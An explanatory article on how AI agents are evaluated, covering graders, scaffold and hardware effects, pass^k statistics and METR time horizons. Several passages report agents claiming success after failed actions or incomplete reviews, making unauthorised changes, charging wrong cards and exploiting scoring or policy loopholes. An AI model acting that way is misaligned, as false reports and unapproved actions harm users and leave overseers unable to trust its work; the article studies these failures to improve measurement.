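# How AI agents are evaluated: long tasks, failure testing and model graders

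## Why is an agent harder to evaluate than a single answer?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through a tool, such as a web browser, a command line or a database query, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and carry out research. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and scoring how it does. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new version is ready, and customers use them to choose between products. The European Union's AI Act also requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act leaves the method almost entirely open.

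Testing a language model used to mean marking answers. An examiner would ask for the baggage allowance on a basic fare, for example, and compare the model's answer with a key. Unlike answers to such questions, an agent's actions can change the world, and a mistake at one step can make later steps harder.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

Suppose an airline wants to test an agent for its service desk. An invented customer, Ana Reis, has a return ticket from Lisbon to Vienna. She asks the agent to move her outbound flight from Thursday to Friday morning, for at most €80 extra. The airline's rules allow the change if the agent quotes the price and gets her consent before charging her card.

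This is one *task*. It has a starting environment (a copy of the reservation system, with Ana's booking, Friday's flights and her two stored cards), an instruction (her message and the airline's rules) and a success criterion (a confirmed seat on a Friday flight that leaves before noon, with no more than €80 charged). A *run* is one attempt by one agent. The *transcript* is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The *outcome* is the state of the reservation system when the run ends, regardless of what the agent has told Ana. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and loop. A *grader* turns the run into a score. A *false pass* is a failed run that the grader passes, and a *false fail* is a successful run that it fails.

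Most of this vocabulary matches *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness", and research papers often call the transcript a "trajectory" or "trace". Anthropic also points out that a score measures the model and its scaffold together, which is easy to forget when reading a leaderboard.

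Ana's request might take ten steps. A *long-horizon task* has many steps that depend on one another and would usually take a skilled person hours or more. The difficulties below mostly get worse as tasks get longer.

### What changes when a system acts

The most basic difficulty is that an agent's early errors change what it sees later. If the agent misreads the date and searches Saturday's flights, every option it sees will be a Saturday flight, so it can choose sensibly among them and still be wrong. Someone who inspects only the final choice won't notice the error.

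Many real runs seem to fail because of an early mistake whose effects show only much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first fault that led to the failure. In the larger of its two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure showed was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of all the failed runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and its agreement with human annotators wasn't measured, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators and also found early mistakes. Its runs were 20 to 200 steps long, and the median first mistake came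 at steps 14, 7 and 2.5 in the three groups for which it gives a figure.

A second problem is that there are many acceptable ways to do the task. The agent can find Ana's booking by reference number or by name, and it can look at prices before times or the other way round. If both the 07:10 and the 09:40 flights meet her conditions, it can choose either. Nobody can write an answer key that lists every good way of changing a flight, whereas a key for a factual question can list the few correct wordings.

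An agent may also misreport what it did, for example by writing "your flight is confirmed" after a booking call that failed. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that 45% of the failures in its airline tasks ended with the agent claiming success. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Newer models still misreport their work. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, even though opening a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't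 mention the gap.

Side effects matter even when the agent reaches the goal. Ana could get her Friday seat but lose her return flight because the agent cancelled the whole booking and rebooked only one leg. The agent could also charge the wrong card, an error that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found in transcripts of flight-booking tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls a run a "harmful success" if it completes a harmless request but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls.

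*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Much of that figure comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. Without those requests, the rate is 4.1%, which is still high for software that sends email on someone's behalf.

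The environment can also change or break during the run. A seat can sell out between the search and the booking, or the reservation system can make the change but lose the confirmation message. An agent that sees no confirmation and tries again may charge Ana twice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

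Some runs break for reasons unrelated to the agent. In one public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model's provider had cut off 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Kapoor and colleagues found at least one similar obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures. Still, a score of zero can mean that the agent was incapable, the task was ambiguous or the test was broken, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

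The same agent, given Ana's message twice, may also search differently the second time and reach a different result, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

### Does a small error rate doom a long run?

Suppose each step of a long task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of *N* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the agent fails nearly two runs in three.

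The same formula gives the task length at which success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that gains which look negligible on short tests can be large on long ones.

I would not want to lose that lesson, but the 37% itself is misleading.

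Agents can repair their mistakes, which the formula ignores. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even among successful runs. If one wrong step were fatal, scores would have been close to zero. Runs in which the agent fixed such an error were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed, though this may be partly because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks. If an agent fixes four in five of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%.

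Wang and colleagues found worse results, with no response in their 95 runs fully removing the error. But they looked only at failed runs, which excludes most successful repairs. Agents are also more likely to catch an obvious error, such as a failed booking call, than a subtle one, such as a misread date. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

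The formula also assumes that errors are independent, when in practice they cluster. Suppose the agent understands the fare rules in nine runs out of ten and makes no mistakes, but misunderstands them in the tenth and gets one step in ten wrong. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 100-step runs because nearly all the errors fall in the same few runs.

Other kinds of dependence have the opposite effect. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the earlier turns. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided this effect, but longer tasks can still lower their accuracy. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes four experiments on two open reasoning models in which asking for twice as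 many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the loss seems to come from the longer prompt. Whatever the cause, accuracy measured on short tasks can overstate accuracy within long ones.

Researchers have had the same argument about time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao replies that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. The 37% therefore depends on one set of assumptions, and only running an agent for 100 steps can show how well it does over that length.

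### Programs, people and judges

The three common kinds of grader are a program, a person, and a *judge*, which is a language model that does the grading. They differ mainly in the evidence available to them.

| Grader | What it works from | What it catches in Ana's case | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The final database or the logged tool calls, compared with conditions written in advance | No Friday reservation exists, whatever the agent wrote | Its author listed only the 07:10 as correct, and the agent booked the 09:40 |
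| Person | The transcript, plus the database if someone provides access | The agent quoted the price in a misleading way | A tired reviewer misses the cancelled return flight |
| Judge | The text in its prompt, usually the transcript | Ana gave her consent, in words nobody predicted | It accepts "your flight is confirmed" although the booking call failed |

Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they check only what someone specified. Anthropic describes one that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". People remain the reference for questions of quality, but they are slow and expensive, especially when a single transcript runs to hundreds of steps. Judges can grade free text at scale, but their verdicts can vary between attempts and need checking against human ones. A *tool-using judge* can inspect the environment itself, for example by querying the reservation system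 to confirm a booking instead of relying on the agent's claim. Anthropic recommends programs where possible, judges where the task needs flexibility, and people to validate both.

### Grading the outcome or the route

Evaluators have to decide whether to grade the final state of the environment (outcome grading), how the agent got there (route grading), or both. Either method can give the wrong verdict on its own.

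Suppose the agent moves Ana to the 09:40 for €60, but charges her card before telling her the price. The database looks the same as it would after a proper run, so an outcome grader passes it, even though the agent broke the airline's rule on consent. Suppose instead that the agent looks up the booking, searches Friday's flights, quotes the price, gets consent and calls the change tool, which returns an error. A route grader that checks off the expected calls in order passes this run, even though Ana still has a Thursday flight. The same grader would fail an agent that reached a good booking through a permitted sequence of calls that the grader's author had not foreseen.

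Anthropic mostly favors grading outcomes, arguing that agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not anticipate. The best evidence against relying on outcomes alone is in *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026). The paper re-examined runs by three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using a judge to look for broken rules, invented facts and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. Counting any violation as a failure also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on outcomes alone, but lost by 16% to 27% under the stricter standard.

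When the researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs, they confirmed about 94% of them, so few were false alarms. The numbers do depend on a strict standard, though, because the researchers disqualify a run for misstating a policy to the customer as well as for carrying out a forbidden transaction. They also found outcome checks that made the opposite error, penalising any change to the database even when the agent had taken a legitimate alternative.

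Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's author had planned for. The benchmark scored the run as a failure. It is hard to tell whether that was a false fail, because it depends on whether the airline would be happy to honour the loophole, which the transcript and the database don't show.

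One workable compromise is to check the outcome and, separately, check the route for forbidden actions without prescribing a sequence. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change the agent made and flags any that are not on the list, regardless of order. Ana's list would contain one change of outbound flight and one charge of up to €80, so the program would flag a cancelled return leg. The consent rule needs a separate check, because the agent could make a permitted charge before Ana agrees to it. Someone also has to write a list for each task before the first run, which in this case means deciding whether Ana's message allows the agent to give up her aisle seat.

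## How much of a score is due to the set-up or to chance?

One model can get several scores on the same benchmark, even if the grader is right about every run. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents on software and systems tasks at the command line. OpenAI's figure for its model GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 is 88.0%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), while Anthropic put the same model at about 81% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, and at 78.2% in Terminus 2, which the benchmark's developers wrote.

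The lowest of these scores is nearly ten points below the highest. Claude Fable 5 was second on that leaderboard, 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5. On a later version of the list, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Fable 5 is 0.6 points ahead. Each score has a margin of about ±2 points, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model is better.

A score applies to a model in a particular set-up, which includes its scaffold, the number of tokens (word fragments) it may produce, its time limit and the machine it works on. Even when none of these change, repeating the test will usually give a slightly different score.

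### How much memory should the agent get?

Anthropic found the hardware problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an Anthropic engineering post from February 2026, traces the mismatch to how the company's system enforced resource limits.

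Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists a recommended amount for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

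To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of runs under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the uncapped one (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred experiments).

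Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but success rose by only about 2, which Anthropic could not distinguish from noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The extra capacity was now also letting agents solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

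The memory limit can determine which AI model does better on a task. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model). Some AI models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory.

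The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in open-source software. These tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 of the problems, with ten runs each, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it has not measured this.

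Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. It recommends that people who run benchmarks guarantee each container a certain amount of computing resources and set a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The limit should be low enough that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition.

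I think "within noise" is the weak point. A small experiment is noisy, so almost any limit would pass. A p-value of 0.40 means Anthropic did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

Terminal-Bench adopted the method in version 4.0, released in August 2026. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. According to Terminal-Bench, the team ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. It also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and responses that exceed the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5, however, used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and sometimes hit the time limit or its output limit. The team says that a setting that allows longer outputs, which it had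 not switched on, might have helped.

With generous limits, we can no longer learn much from the benchmark about how an agent copes with scarce time or memory. That seems acceptable for a test of what agents can do at all, but a company that plans to run agents on small machines would want stricter limits.

A change in the first digit of Terminal-Bench's version number now means that earlier runs are no longer comparable with new ones and must be repeated. In late October 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard was still using version 4.0.0.

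### What happens when only the scaffold changes?

Some comparisons of scaffolds report very large effects. *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026) found that the scores of five scaffolds running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points. But one of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so at least part of the difference came from how well each scaffold was connected.

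In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared scaffolds under more equal conditions. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with largely identical system prompts and the same 15-minute limit. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, although token use differed far more. The 95% confidence interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18 points, so even that difference was only borderline significant. They ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, which makes it hard to tell a scaffold effect from chance.

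In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added the missing control by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed. They used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same set-up switched a median of 13% of results between pass and fail. Changing the scaffold also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On about 445 tasks attempted by four of the models, the scaffolds Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence that the two perform similarly than a high p-value would be, because the interval rules out an average difference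 of more than about a point.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did matter, though. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended that way, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits this explanation, but it could still be due to chance (p = 0.076).

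With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. The effect of reasoning settings can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its score on the hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds.

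So there is little support for adding a few points to every score from a "good" scaffold, or for assuming that scaffolds don't matter. GPT-5.5's 5-point gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2 looks too large to be chance, if the leaderboard's error margins are right, and may reflect another of these pairings. Fable 5's 2.7-point gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 could easily be chance.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

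An agent's score can change when a test is rerun, partly because language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same output every time.

An agent's score can change when the same test is repeated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, because small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests can still change a token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent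 of their tokens and then followed different strategies. For one model, temperature zero also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

An average over runs hides something that users care about. If the airline's agent changes Ana's flight correctly today, will it do the same for the next seven customers with the same request? Two measures describe this. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the standard estimates are:

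pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks. Each task needs at least *k* runs.

The pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. If the agent's true chance of success is *p* and its runs are independent, each group has a *p*ᵏ chance of being all successes, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The simpler formula (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* runs, is too high on average. For an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten, the simpler formula puts pass^8 at 0.9⁸, or 43%. Only nine of the 45 possible groups of eight runs leave out the failure, so the unbiased estimate is 20%.

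Agents with the same average score can perform very differently on individual tasks. For example, two hypothetical agents could both succeed in 60% of runs, even if one has a 60% chance of success on every task while the other always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 20% chance on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 60% on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
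| Uneven: 100% on half, 20% on half | 60% | 91.6% | 50.0% |

The airline would probably prefer the uneven agent if it could identify the requests the agent handles reliably and send the rest to a person. A programmer with a good set of tests might prefer the even agent, since they could run it eight times and keep a version that passes. A high pass@k wouldn't help Ana much, because a successful eighth attempt doesn't undo seven wrong charges to her card.

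The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded in roughly 60% of single attempts at the benchmark's retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. This gap explains why many later evaluations report consistency as well as average success.

Real agents tend to be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. This unevenness also affects the margin of error.

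### Why don't more runs fix a small benchmark?

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each of them once and succeeds on 60%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from its true value, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 66) ≈ 0.060,

or 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so it runs from roughly 48% to 72%.

Running each task several times averages out the luck of individual runs, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. If the developers had written 66 different tasks of the same general kind, some agents would have scored higher and others lower.

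For a benchmark of *N* tasks with *n* runs each, the squared standard error is

*B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nn*).

*B* is the variance between tasks, meaning how much the agent's true success rate differs from one task to another. *W* is the average variance between runs at the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. For the even agent *B* is zero and *W* is 0.24, while for the uneven agent *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08. On 66 tasks, their standard errors are:

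| Runs per task | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.9 points |

Running 330 different tasks once each would take as many runs as running 66 tasks five times, and would reduce the standard error of both agents' scores to 2.7 points. However, new tasks are much harder to get than extra runs.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard with 64.8% ± 3.1, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%. The ±3.1 covers only variation between runs, and the published scores are consistent with five runs per task. If ±3.1 is a 95% margin, the formula implies that including chance in the selection of tasks would widen it to about ±10.

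The wider margin is a rough guide at best, because nobody drew these 66 tasks at random from a larger collection. But the narrow margin only indicates how Opus 5.5 would do if it attempted the same 66 tasks again, and most people who consult the leaderboard want to know how it would do on other work.

### When tasks resemble one another

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, but often they aren't. Nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a single project, the web framework Django. How well an agent understands Django's code will probably affect its results on many of those tasks at once. The 500 tasks then carry less information than 500 unrelated ones would.

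Clustered standard errors account for correlation between the scores of related tasks. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task's score, adds up these differences within each group of related tasks, and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds the squares together, takes the square root, and divides it by the number of tasks to get the clustered standard error. If tasks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

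For groups of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two results in the same group. Suppose the 66 tasks were 22 sets of three similar ones, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance would double, and the standard error would rise from 6.0 to 8.5 points. Adjusting for groups this way is unreliable when there are only a few, so it is a poor substitute for a varied benchmark.

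Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, so their results aren't independent. An evaluator who runs 66 tasks five times each and treats the results as 330 independent tests will report a standard error of about 2.7 points at 60% success, however much the agent's success rate varies between tasks. If it varies widely, the correct figure can be nearly twice that.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

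Many decisions depend only on the difference between two agents' scores, which evaluators can measure more precisely than either score. If both agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference.

Suppose agent X solves 40 of the 66 tasks and agent Y solves 33, a difference of 10.6 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 8.6 points for the difference. Both agents solve 28 of the tasks and both fail 21, while X alone solves 12 and Y alone solves 5. Only those last 17 tasks help show which agent is better, and a paired calculation based on them reduces the standard error to 6.1 points, about the same reduction as doubling the number of tasks would give.

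A 12 to 5 split in the 17 disagreements still isn't enough to be confident that X is better. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test.

Liu and Han calculated how large a difference between scaffolds their task sets could detect. Two runs over their 45 hardest tasks typically disagreed on only six. Even if all six favoured the same scaffold, the result would be barely statistically significant. With those 45 tasks, they would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a 2-point difference equally reliably would take roughly 2,800 tasks at one run each, far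 more than most agent benchmarks have.

Pairing does not remove chance variation between runs either. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correcting for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Someone who had done only the second run could reasonably have concluded that the choice of scaffold affected the score.

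### What should a score report disclose?

A report should let someone else repeat the test. The web page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which reports a score of 82% for Claude Mythos Preview, is a fairly good example. It lists 89 tasks with five attempts each, the Terminus 2 scaffold, the maximum reasoning effort, a budget of a million tokens per task and a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Containers were guaranteed the recommended resources and could use up to three times that amount, and the benchmark's own time limits applied. The page also notes that OpenAI used a specialised scaffold for GPT-5.4's score of 75.1%, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

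The exact versions of the benchmark and the scaffold also matter, as do the dates of the runs if the model is accessed through a service whose speed varies.

Evaluators should report how they counted runs that crashed because of the infrastructure. Vats and Golev counted them as failures, while Liu and Han left them out of the total. If 60% of all runs succeed and 5.8% crash, leaving out the crashes raises the score from 60% to 63.7%. Counting crashes as failures penalizes the agent for server faults, but leaving them out inflates the score if most of those runs would have failed anyway, as Anthropic found for runs that its memory limits had killed.

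The best score an evaluator gets also depends on how many set-ups they tried. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and scaffold, but its model pages list only the best combination. Listing the best is a sensible way to show what a model can do, but it favours lucky scores. If five scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Rerunning the top-scoring scaffold and reporting the new score would remove this bias.

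A report's statistics need to include the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and a margin of error, with a note on whether the margin covers the choice of tasks or only variation between runs. The most useful addition is a file with the result of every run on every task. Readers can use it to calculate pass^k, group related tasks, and make a paired comparison with an agent that the original evaluator never tested.

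## What does it mean to say that an agent can do a task of a given length?

Few people would know how capable an agent must be to score 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. METR, a research non-profit, uses a measure that is easier to picture, based on how long a skilled person takes to do the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a 10-hour horizon should have an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 10 hours.

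METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its results, explains that the horizon uses human time only as a measure of a task's difficulty. It is not the length of time an agent can keep working unsupervised, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a curve

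METR's current public suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take less than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR times paid professionals as they do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours, and a fourth person who gave up after 12 hours would not change it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts, but for 29% of tasks METR had no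 usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each run passes or fails. Reviewers check for runs that exploited the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when success is plotted against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon for any other probability *p* follows from the same two numbers:

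horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Take an invented agent with *h* = 10 hours and β = 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 10 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 30% |
| 100 hours | 20% |

With β = 1.2 the 50% horizon would still be 10 hours, but the 80% horizon would be a little over 3 hours. The first agent is more realistic, since METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were about 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%.

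The formula also gives the first agent a 99% horizon of 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve to each sample. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, unlike the margins of error on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard.

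### Why a 10-hour horizon doesn't cover every 10-hour job

Suppose the airline's pricing manager spends 10 hours a month revising fare rules. The airline should not expect an agent with a 10-hour horizon to take over the job.

Even on METR's tasks, the agent would fail half the time at that length, and trying again might not help. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An airline whose job resembled the tasks GPT-5 always failed could run the agent repeatedly without getting a usable set of rules.

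The manager also knows things that the agent doesn't, such as which routes have a new competitor and why last year's rules caused complaints. The professionals METR timed started without that kind of knowledge, so METR compares its task lengths to the time a new hire or freelance contractor would need. If a newcomer would need a week for the fare rules, the job is a week long on METR's scale.

Working with fare rules also differs from most of the tasks in the suite. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Many jobs also depend on other people, and no program can score them.

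METR wants long tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new problem, so ten separate one-hour tasks don't count as a ten-hour task.

Agents can also do better than their horizon suggests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points to agents that had written imperfect versions of a web browser or a C compiler, which would have taken a person working alone weeks or months. Those projects had very precise specifications.

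### The suite runs out of hard tasks

An agent's time horizon is easiest to measure when the test suite has plenty of both shorter and longer tasks. By late 2025, the best agents' horizons were approaching the length of the longest tasks in METR's suite.

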